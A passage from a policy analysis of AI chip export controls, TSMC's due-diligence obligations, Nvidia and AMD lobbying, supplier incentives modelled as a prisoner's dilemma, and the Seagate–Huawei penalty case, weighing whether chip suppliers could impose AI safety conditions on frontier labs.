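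In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to Taiwan News. The legal maximum is twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine would mean sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 a die.

Seagate's $300 million penalty was only about 27% of the $1.1 billion of disk drives it had sold to Huawei. Bosch paid half the value of its sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). At those rates, TSMC would pay a penalty of $140 million to $250 million on $500 million of sales.

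These rates may be too low to deter a foundry that has spare capacity. TSMC's gross margin was about 60% in 2025, so refusing a $500 million order would cost it $300 million in gross profit if nobody else wanted the capacity. That exceeds the fine at either rate, even if TSMC were certain to be caught. If TSMC could resell 90% of the capacity, refusing would cost only $30 million, and a 22% chance of a fine at Seagate's rate would be enough to justify refusing. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise fines further.

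The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a settlement with TSMC. When the possible penalty became public, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reported that it was unclear how or when the case would end. The investigation has still made TSMC's screening much stricter, mostly because the US government changed the rules.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

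Until 2025, a foundry mostly had to watch for warning signs. Under guidance from October 2023, one sign was a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A dishonest designer could order a smaller die and have another company package it into something more powerful. TSMC might not have been able to check, because some contracts stop a foundry from analysing the customer's design files.

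The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the default for foundries and packaging companies that export logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data) made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer. These exporters must presume that each such chip is a restricted chip for AI data centres, and get any licence that this requires, unless someone the government trusts vouches for it. There were originally three ways to lift the presumption.

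| Who vouches | What lifts the presumption | Open since November 2026 to designers in China or with Chinese parents? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | The government has approved it, or it qualifies temporarily as an "authorized" designer | No, because they can't qualify |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the transistor count is low enough | No |
| An approved packaging company | It packages the chip and confirms the same thing | No |

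The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Google's parent company, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC. To join either list, a company applies to a committee of government agencies, which considers the company's record on export controls, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion.

The usual limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. It rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The exporter estimates the count as follows:

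transistor count = transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre × area of the die

Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors in a square millimetre. A 300-square-millimetre die would count as 27 billion transistors and pass, but two of them in one package would count as 54 billion and fail. The designer can't lower the count by claiming to have left part of the die empty, because the formula uses the number of transistors the process could fit.

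Authorized designers are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. They must give TSMC information about themselves, which TSMC passes to the US government every three months. Each report names the designer and lists the restricted or presumed-restricted chips it bought and how many. TSMC must also complete a questionnaire on matters such as whether the designer is a real business and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If it can't resolve a worrying answer, it has to investigate before going ahead. The government planned to limit this status to companies that had applied for full approval, starting in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December.

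The rule puts the burden of proof on the foundry. If the foundry lacks the necessary information, it can't lawfully ship the chip without a licence and loses the sale, so it no longer gains by asking fewer questions. The bureau chose foundries for the reporting because only a few can make these chips, and those few deal with many designers and packagers.

The rule was in doubt for much of 2026 because it depended partly on Biden-era controls that the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the government's May guidance did not mention any duty for chip producers to check where their orders ended up. In June two senators asked the bureau to deal with foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that could order custom chips from TSMC, according to the Miami Herald. A July letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website described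 the gap as still open. In August the House Select Committee on China reported that its chairman had asked the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule still applied (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

The bureau's November 2026 rule closed the second and third routes to designers based, or with parent companies, in China and several other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to ETNews' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026). The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using front companies in South-east Asia to order chips that stayed just under the transistor limit.

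The day after the rule took effect, The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, citing two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers could generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC also began checking customers' major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely. Before then, some Chinese AI chip designers had been using its 7-nanometre process, according to another source.

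TSMC can therefore refuse whole groups of customers within days. Some of that business may move permanently to Chinese foundries, since Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) predicts that China's chipmakers will benefit. But like other export-control cases, the November refusals are poor evidence about safety conditions, because the law required them and a foundry can check a customer's owners and the manufacturing process.

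### What TSMC would gain and lose

TSMC has much less money at stake than Nvidia in any one AI buyer. In the earlier example of a refused $10 billion order that nobody else wants, Nvidia loses $7.48 billion of gross profit. If TSMC would have received a third of the production cost, it loses $840 million of revenue and about $500 million of gross profit, which is one fifteenth of Nvidia's loss.

TSMC usually loses even less than that, because it also makes the chips the buyer switches to. If OpenAI replaced Nvidia's chips with AMD's or its own, Nvidia would lose the sale, but TSMC would still make the replacements. In the earlier cost formula, S (the profit on later sales that go to rivals) could therefore be large for Nvidia and close to zero for TSMC.

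Capacity is also easier to reallocate than finished chips, because TSMC can use much of the same equipment to make chips for different designers but can't sell Nvidia's finished dies to AMD. But in a slump, lost orders hurt a foundry badly, because it has to pay for its factories whether or not they are busy. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, mostly in new capacity.

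The bigger danger for TSMC is angering a customer as large as Nvidia or Apple. Nvidia couldn't leave soon, but it could give its next generation of chips to Samsung or Intel and help them improve. TSMC tells its customers that it doesn't compete with them and will protect their designs. If TSMC started to judge how its customers chose their own buyers, it would weaken that promise, and even designers that had nothing to do with AI might want a second foundry.

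TSMC is also badly placed to single out a reckless lab. It knows how many dies Nvidia ordered, but the dies are identical whichever lab they end up with. It could punish the reckless lab only by withholding chips from Nvidia, which would hurt thousands of other buyers. TSMC knows more about where custom chips will go, since Google's TPUs have so far mostly been for Google, and OpenAI's Jalapeño is for OpenAI. Its conditions would therefore work best on companies with custom chips, which are also the companies that could most easily escape conditions from Nvidia.

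TSMC has to satisfy two governments. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of the company and since 2025 has required a licence for exports to Huawei. The United States can control what TSMC makes in Taiwan because the factories there use American technology. It also awarded TSMC $6.6 billion towards its factories in Arizona. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei* said this gives the company a further reason to show that it obeys US rules.

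Washington and Taipei would probably both object if TSMC refused an American lab on its own initiative. Washington already takes an interest in who gets TSMC's capacity. Under the January 2026 policy on chips such as the H200, exporters must certify that their sales won't take foundry capacity away from more advanced chips, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Taipei relies on American support against China and would not want a Taiwanese company to start a dispute over American AI. But if Washington asked for a safety condition, the goodwill from agreeing (G in the formula) would be worth more to TSMC than to an American supplier.

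### Could TSMC make designers do the screening?

TSMC could avoid judging labs itself by requiring each chip designer to screen its buyers. Its manufacturing contract with Nvidia might require Nvidia to obtain an outside tester's report before selling more than a certain number of chips for use by a frontier lab. Nvidia would put the same requirement in its own contracts, and TSMC would check Nvidia's records once a year.

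The due-diligence rule already works a little like this, since authorized designers have to give TSMC information before it can make their chips under that route. But the government requires that information, and it is about the designers themselves. TSMC is not known to have required designers to screen their buyers for AI safety.

Under this arrangement, TSMC could give Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom the same terms, so none of them would lose buyers to the others by complying. TSMC could also penalize a breach without stopping production. If it moved 2% of Nvidia's capacity to other customers for one quarter, Nvidia would lose about $2.3 billion of revenue and $1.7 billion of gross profit at October's sales. TSMC would lose almost nothing during a shortage, because other designers would take the capacity.

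But a requirement set by TSMC would pass through one more contract than a condition set by Nvidia, and TSMC would see only what designers chose to record. TSMC might have records showing that every designer had asked for a tester's report, even though a lab without such a report had rented the chips from a neocloud.

TSMC also has little reason to start. Outside testing would bring it few extra sales, and Nvidia would resent the penalty even if it never had to pay it. TSMC would be much more likely to act if the US government told it to, as it did in November. Washington could more simply regulate American designers and labs directly. A requirement on TSMC would be most useful when a foreign lab orders its own chip, because US officials may have no direct power over that lab but can still control the factory it needs.

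## What does suppliers' lobbying show about what they want?

No chip supplier is known to have imposed a safety condition, so no sales figures show what one would cost. But Nvidia and AMD have spent years trying to stop the US government from restricting their sales, and how much a company will spend to block a rule is evidence of how much it expects the rule to cost. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want from what they do.

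Lobbying against a rule is worth paying for if

cost of the rule > spending on lobbying ÷ reduction in the rule's probability

The rules a supplier chooses to fight are usually better evidence of what it wants than the amount it spends on lobbying. Suppose Nvidia spends $5 million on lobbying and makes a rule one percentage point less likely. The money is well spent only if the rule would cost Nvidia more than $500 million. But that figure is a minimum, because Nvidia might spend the same $5 million to fight a rule that would cost it $50 billion if it thought more lobbyists wouldn't help.

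### What Nvidia and AMD spent

Nvidia did little lobbying before 2025. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. A year later it spent close to $1 million in a quarter. Its total for 2025 was $4.97 million, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. Nvidia's spending continued at about the same rate in 2026, with $1.29 million in the first quarter and $1.25 million in the second.

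AMD spent $590,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, $1.47 million in the third and $1.67 million in the fourth. These three quarters alone total $3.73 million, so AMD probably spent about as much over the year as Nvidia, a far larger company. In the first quarter, AMD (2025) reported lobbying on changes to export rules but named no bill on the subject. By the fourth, AMD (2026) named the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act. Some of the increase in spending may have gone to AMD's lobbying on subsidies and investment rules.

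*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (CBS News, 1 December 2026) gives a larger figure. It reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China. Teter helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group where he is a longtime board member.

It is unclear what CBS included in its $10.5 million figure. The association spent $1.82 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and adding Nvidia's own spending brings the total to $6.8 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the other $3.7 million in the disclosures. CBS may have counted a longer period or other groups.

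All these sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's profits. At its October 2026 rate, Nvidia earns $4.97 million of gross profit in about eight minutes. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta spent more than five times that amount, $26.29 million, on lobbying in 2025. Even Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

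Much of Nvidia's influence doesn't appear in these totals. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Huang has met Trump repeatedly and sits on his council of science advisers, and Nvidia gave money to Trump's inaugural fund. In August 2026 the company also formed a political action committee, which can donate to candidates (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

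### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Supporters wanted exporters to verify that they had no backlog of American orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft, which would have been among the first offered the chips, backed the bill.

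Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would also restrict ordinary computer chips. It also attacked the bill's supporters. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes a campaign that presented a Republican proposal as the work of left-wing "A.I. doomers", and reports that Nvidia might have sold China up to $50 billion of AI chips over the following year. The White House also lobbied against the bill, according to the investor site Parameter.

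The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the omission on 3 December, the day Huang met Trump and Republican senators. The act had not become law a year later, and Nvidia didn't mention it in its lobbying report for early 2026.

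The amount Nvidia spends on lobbying reveals little about what it wants, because the sales at stake are so large. At a 50% gross margin, which it earned under the later 25% tariff, the $50 billion of sales would bring in $25 billion of gross profit. Spending its entire 2025 lobbying budget would be worthwhile if that raised the chance of keeping those sales by 0.02 percentage points.

It is also odd that Nvidia fought so hard when chips were scarce. American buyers would have taken most of the chips that Nvidia could not sell to China, so the immediate loss would have been small. Its opposition suggests that it cared more about later sales to Chinese customers (S in the earlier formula), or did not expect the shortage to last. Either concern could also make it reluctant to lose a frontier lab as a customer over a safety condition, even if other buyers were waiting.

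### The Chip Security Act and the argument over back doors

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would let companies export advanced chips only if the chips had a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it. The bill had not become law by the autumn of 2026, when Congress was considering a modified version for the 2027 defence bill.

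Nvidia publicly objected to back doors and kill switches in August 2025, soon after the Chinese government asked whether the company's H20 chip contained hidden vulnerabilities. A *back door* is a hidden way into a system, and a *kill switch* lets someone disable a chip remotely. In a statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find any such feature, and that a permanent flaw in the hardware would endanger every customer and make people distrust American technology. He distinguished these features from software that owners choose to install, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

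The argument is strong against a kill switch, since an attacker who gained control of one could shut down hospitals or banks that rely on the chips. It is much weaker against the Chip Security Act, because the location check the Act would require doesn't need a kill switch or access to the customer's data.

Nvidia's later behaviour supports this distinction. It accepted monitoring in a form that it designed and controlled when it required overseas neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software. But those neoclouds can no longer choose whether to use the software, so Nvidia has given up the part of Reber's distinction that relied on customer choice.

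The bill would not ban any legal sale, so lost revenue from licensed sales can't explain opposition to it. Nvidia may have feared that foreign customers would distrust its chips, as some Chinese customers did. It may also have feared losing sales to buyers who planned to divert the chips, or becoming legally responsible for acting on what the checks revealed. The lobbying record doesn't show which of these motives Nvidia had.

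The kill switch matters more than the location check for safety conditions, because a supplier could use it to punish a lab that broke its promises after delivery. Reber's statement rules out kill switches altogether.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the 2027 defence bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on exporting the most advanced AI chips into law and give Congress more control over export licences. The version introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would treat such exports rather like arms sales, which Congress can review and block. This would stop an administration from relaxing the controls on its own, as Trump did for the H200.

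The Senate added the act to its version of the 2027 defence bill in July 2026, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure that stays in the final text is very likely to become law. But lobbyists can often defeat a measure by persuading a few negotiators to remove it.

Mills, citing Politico, reports that in September Nvidia and AMD urged the White House and senior Commerce Department officials to get the chip provisions removed or softened. The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and cut American companies off from a large market. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants a halt to sales of advanced chips to China, accused Nvidia of bending policy to suit its revenue.

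By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Later that month, White House officials gave congressional staff their views on the export measures. On 17 November the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), to leave chip rules out of the bill. As far as public reports show, the fate of the AI OVERWATCH Act was still undecided in early December.

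### Laws about AI safety

Nvidia's disclosures contain little evidence that it lobbies much on AI safety. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) named three bills, all about exports: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns the rental of computing power. It also reported lobbying on artificial intelligence under the headings of energy, competition, computing and defence, but named no bills there.

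Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have taken a public position on either of two state laws that apply directly to frontier labs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties.

One explanation for the suppliers' silence is that they don't expect such laws to cost them much. A lab can publish a safety framework and still buy as many chips as before. If so, suppliers may also accept safety conditions that require disclosure or testing, but their silence is no reason to expect them to accept limits on training.

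Another possibility is that Nvidia leaves lobbying to others. It belongs to TechNet, a trade group that has opposed a chatbot safety bill in Wisconsin and a Rhode Island bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm. TechNet says its position prevailed on 87% of the 808 state bills it worked on in 2025. But TechNet represents many technology companies, so we can't tell from its positions how much Nvidia cared about any of these bills.

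Huang has opposed regulation more directly. In December 2025 he urged Congress not to let states regulate AI, arguing that different rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt. He could have held that view and still supported a single federal law, but in September 2026 he said the country needed no new AI laws.

### Why oppose a rule that also binds rivals?

The three bills would apply to AMD as well as Nvidia, and both companies have lobbied against such rules. They must have reasons other than the fear of losing customers to each other, because a rule that applied to both would give customers no reason to switch.

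Nvidia and AMD have more than one reason to oppose export controls. The simplest is that the controls can reduce their combined sales. Another is that Huawei can sell to Chinese customers whom they have to refuse. The first reason could also apply to a safety law in the United States, depending on what the law required. Foreign competition would matter much less, since an American lab has little prospect of replacing its Nvidia chips with Huawei's. The US government warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

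Suppliers may also dislike regulation less than their lobbying suggests. A company can accept a bill's purpose but oppose the bill because it is badly written, and Fleet Intelligence is some evidence that Nvidia did this with location checks. A company may also ask Congress to drop a bill because it hopes to get a weaker one, and the 25% tariff shows that Nvidia can tolerate expensive conditions.

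Lobbying reports reveal little about what suppliers want, because they list the bills a company discussed but not what it asked for. Trade groups' lobbying is even harder to interpret. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association claimed that Nvidia's Teter had co-opted the group to fight controls, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS report. If so, the group's campaign may reflect what Nvidia wanted more than what AMD or the other members wanted.

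### The argument for selling widely

Nvidia may also believe that selling chips widely is good for the United States. The argument is that when programmers around the world write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, they make the company's chips more useful to other buyers, and the sales pay for research on better chips. If the United States blocks these sales, on this view, those programmers will write for Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei will gain the customers, money and experience to compete with Nvidia everywhere.

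Several officials in the Trump administration agree. AI Frontiers' critical essay *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan: "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks warned that China was offering poorer countries Huawei chips together with models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, compared this with 5G mobile networks, where many countries bought Huawei equipment because America offered no attractive package. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 therefore called for exporting the whole "stack", from chips to models and applications.

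Supporters can point to Nvidia's decline in China. According to Mills, the research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to rise to about half. A country that depends on American chips is also vulnerable to American pressure until it replaces them.

The essay's main reply is that chips and models aren't sold as a package. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software too, but an Nvidia chip can run anyone's model. Of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Selling more chips abroad could therefore help Chinese labs compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were themselves short of chips. Once a company has sold a chip, it also has little control over whether the buyer uses it for weapons or cyberattacks.

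The essay also argued that Huawei probably could not replace Nvidia in other countries soon. Huawei was expected to make about 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to meet even China's demand, and did not plan to match the H200's performance until the end of 2027. The essay suggested renting out chips in American data centres instead, so that foreign customers would still pay American companies, and cloud providers could check users' identities and stop dangerous training runs.

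The case for wide sales is strongest in countries that have no chip industry of their own and could buy from either Nvidia or Huawei. It is weaker for China, since the Chinese government has discouraged purchases even of chips that the US government allowed. A shortage also weakens the case, because each chip Nvidia sells to China is one it can't sell to a country that might otherwise turn to Huawei.

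It is hard to tell whether Nvidia believes the argument, because the policy would also increase its profits. Renting, the critics' alternative, would put Nvidia at a commercial disadvantage because foreign customers would deal with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own chips and could steer customers towards them.

The argument gives little reason to oppose a safety condition on an American lab, which wouldn't switch to Huawei if Nvidia refused to supply it. Nvidia could argue instead that the condition would slow the lab down and help Chinese labs catch up. This would have some force against a long limit on training, but much less against outside testing that takes a few weeks.

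### What changed after November 2026

After the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments to China and tightened its checks on buyers. But there is no public sign that Nvidia or AMD has dropped its opposition to the export bills. The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache* reported that the scandal had led to a new push for controls. Lobbying spending figures for this period won't be available until companies file their fourth-quarter reports in January 2027.

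The scandal also exposed a conflict of interest at Nvidia. Huang told House lawmakers on 1 December that Teter ran export compliance and customer checks, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). So the executive responsible for refusing suspicious buyers was also leading the campaign to let Nvidia sell more. The new post of chief compliance officer could separate these jobs if its holder doesn't report to Teter.

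Nvidia may hope that its own measures will persuade Congress not to pass stricter ones. It can change Fleet Intelligence or stop requiring it at any time, which it could not do with a legal duty. But Nvidia now has a reason it lacked in 2025 to support a law on location checks. It requires its overseas neocloud customers to accept monitoring, and AMD is not known to do the same. A law that applied to both companies would stop AMD from winning customers who want to avoid monitoring.

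## What happens if only one supplier screens its buyers?

If Nvidia screens its buyers and AMD doesn't, a buyer that Nvidia turns away may get its chips from AMD instead. Nvidia then loses the profit from that sale, and any harm the buyer does could still lead to new laws or public anger that hurt both suppliers.

### A game with two suppliers

Suppose a risky buyer is worth 10 in profit, which Nvidia and AMD split equally if both sell to it. If either company supplies the buyer, the expected backlash costs the two of them 12 in total. The table shows each supplier's result if the backlash hits both companies equally, and if it hits only those that sold.

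| What the suppliers do | Backlash hits both | Backlash hits only sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 each | 0 each |
| One sells | 4 for the seller, −6 for the refuser | −2 for the seller, 0 for the refuser |
| Both sell | −1 each | −1 each |

When the backlash hits both companies, Nvidia does better by selling, whether or not AMD sells. If AMD refuses, Nvidia gets 4 by selling and 0 by refusing. If AMD sells, Nvidia loses 1 by selling and 6 by refusing. AMD faces the same choice, so the two are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sell and each loses 1, although both would prefer that neither sold.

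When only sellers pay, each supplier does better by refusing. A supplier that refuses gets 0 whatever its rival does, but it loses 2 if it sells alone and 1 if both sell. The danger from the buyer and the total cost are the same as before.

A real backlash would probably fall partly on the seller and partly on the whole industry. With these numbers, selling is the better choice if less than two-thirds of the cost falls on sellers alone, and refusing is better if more than five-sixths does. In between, each supplier does best by copying the other. For example, if three-quarters of the cost falls on sellers alone, a supplier loses 0.5 if only it sells, 1.5 if only its rival sells, and 1 if both sell. In this middle range, a supplier that refuses publicly could persuade its rival to refuse too.

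The suppliers' incentives also change if they face the same choice every year. When the backlash hits both, each supplier can threaten to sell to all risky buyers in future if the other sells to one now. A supplier that did so would gain 4 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year. This deters any supplier that values next year's profit at 80% or more of this year's, as most companies probably do. But the threat works only if each supplier knows whether the other is selling to risky buyers, and chip contracts are mostly confidential.

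Nvidia is also much larger than AMD. If a shared backlash reduced Nvidia's payoff by 11 and AMD's by only 1, Nvidia would want to refuse to sell as long as AMD also refused. But AMD would sell, because it would gain 9 by selling alone, and Nvidia would then do better by selling too. The smaller supplier is therefore more likely to abandon a joint refusal.

### Nvidia's approved-buyer list

The nearest real case is Nvidia, whose list of approved Asian buyers in July 2026 left out more than half of its previous customers in the region. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, sent inspectors to customers and telephoned them to check that their businesses were genuine. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) notes that the reports come from three people who spoke to the Financial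 Times. The reports don't give the number of companies still on the list.

There seems to be no public account of what the excluded buyers did next. They could have reapplied, rented chips from an approved cloud company, or bought smuggled ones. Those with a Chinese parent company could not legally switch to AMD's advanced chips, because the same US licence requirement covers them. But a company that Nvidia rejected over incomplete paperwork might have been able to switch.

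The Next Web argued that the list would send business to Chinese chipmakers, but gave no sales figures. Any gain was probably small, since Huawei has struggled to make enough chips even for China. AMD's revenue grew 45% in the year to its third quarter, less than half as fast as Nvidia's, so AMD was not catching up overall. But it could have won several hundred million dollars of orders from excluded buyers without visibly changing these figures.

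The exclusions did not obviously hurt Nvidia's sales. Its revenue rose 20% to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The quarter began about two weeks after news of the list, so almost all of that revenue came from sales made after the exclusions.

The 20% rise makes a very large loss unlikely but is consistent with a small one. Suppose the excluded buyers had provided 3% of the previous quarter's revenue, or $2.9 billion, and then bought nothing. Nvidia would still have reached $115.8 billion if its other customers had spent 24% more. Nvidia also beat its forecast for the quarter, but this doesn't rule out a loss, because it made the forecast in August, when it already knew which buyers it had excluded.

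The shortage makes the result even harder to interpret, because Nvidia could sell other customers the chips that the excluded buyers would have bought. The list probably cost Nvidia little revenue while chips were scarce, but it may cost more when chips are plentiful.

The list may have been harder on the buyers. Analysts quoted in *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) expected longer waits and higher compliance costs even in India, which was not a main target. They thought start-ups would suffer most because they have smaller legal teams and tighter budgets. A safety condition that applied to every buyer could have a similar effect, but outside testing would mostly affect a few large labs that can afford it.

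One of those analysts, Pareekh Jain, expected AMD and Intel to adopt similar checks because the US government "won't let other companies create loopholes". If he is right, the risk Nvidia took by moving first was only temporary. If Nvidia required outside testing of AI models, it could not count on AMD to follow, because AMD is under no comparable pressure to do so.

### A limit on whom cloud companies serve

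In November 2026 Nvidia went further and told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The requirement applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

This is an important precedent for safety conditions because Nvidia was trying to control whom cloud companies rent to. Nvidia could similarly tell them not to serve frontier labs that refuse outside testing. But a 51% threshold is fairly easy to check from a company's accounts, and it still lets the company earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers. A ban on renting to a particular lab would work only if it covered nearly all of Nvidia's cloud customers.

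The 51% requirement also seems to have gone beyond the law. US rules did not yet generally restrict renting computing power to Chinese companies, so a cloud company could in principle have avoided Nvidia's limit by buying from AMD. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction that the requirement would "definitely hurt business". But AMD had little time to benefit, because the Commerce Department's rule on rental took effect on 19 November and covered both companies' chips.

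A week later, Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop shipping machines with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reported that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers their orders would not arrive. The new rule required licences for sales to these countries but did not ban them, so Nvidia may have stopped all shipments there while it worked out how to comply. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

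Nvidia was probably willing to act before AMD because Nvidia suffered most of the political damage from smuggling. The smuggled chips in the main cases were Nvidia's, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive. Its position was therefore closer to the version of the game in which only the suppliers that sold to the offending buyer are harmed. By contrast, a disaster caused by an American lab might lead to laws that affect every supplier, including any that had refused to serve the lab.

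### The Seagate case

Hard disk drives provide a clearer example of what a supplier can gain when its rivals refuse a buyer. Only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba make them. In August 2020 the United States began requiring a licence to sell Huawei many foreign-made products that depended on American technology. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued.

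Seagate's finance chief told an investor conference that September that he saw no restriction on supplying Huawei, and within days Seagate was Huawei's only supplier of hard drives. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, the company had wrongly assumed that only the last stage of its manufacturing counted under the export rules.

Huawei's purchases from Seagate rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. Seagate's share of the world market rose by five percentage points in one quarter, to 51%, according to Deutsche Bank figures cited in a 2021 report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year agreement that made Seagate Huawei's priority supplier.

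Seagate soon couldn't make enough drives. It cut an American customer's allocation to send more to China, but Huawei still nearly stopped a production line. The refusals by Western Digital and Toshiba therefore limited Huawei's supply, although Seagate replaced much of what they would have sold.

Seagate had sold Huawei 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion by the end of September 2021. In April 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, which was more than twice its estimated net profit on those sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). Seagate also had to accept several years of audits, and the government could suspend its right to export if it broke the terms.

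Investors also sued Seagate, claiming it had hidden the violations from them. Seagate denied wrongdoing in that case but agreed to pay $175 million, Bloomberg Law's *Seagate Reaches $175 Million Investor Settlement on Huawei Sales* (2026) reported in June. Seagate expected its insurers to cover about $70 million of this, according to Stocktwits' *STX Stock Gains Over 6%*. The remaining $105 million would bring Seagate's own costs to $405 million, at least $255 million more than its net profit from the sales.

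Seagate would have paid for most of its research and offices even without the Huawei sales, so it makes sense to measure its gain by gross profit, which makes the comparison closer. At a gross margin of 27%, roughly what Seagate earned across its business at the time, the sales brought in about $300 million in gross profit. The penalty alone would have cancelled that gain, and the investor settlement would have turned it into a loss of about $105 million. But Seagate would have sold some of the drives to other customers anyway, so its true gain was smaller.

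Seagate could pay the $300 million penalty at $15 million a quarter until July 2028, which reduced its value in 2023 to about $260 million at an interest rate of 5%. Investors had expected a fine of $500 million to $1 billion, according to the South China Morning Post.

The Senate staff thought Seagate had probably calculated that its profits would exceed any penalty. On the figures above, shipping would have made financial sense if Seagate put the chance of paying the full $405 million below 37% (using net profit) or about 74% (using gross profit). But a company that knew it was breaking the law would be unlikely to announce its plans at an investor conference, so an honest mistake seems more likely at first. That explanation is weaker after January 2021, when one of Seagate's equipment suppliers warned it about the rule and Seagate kept shipping.

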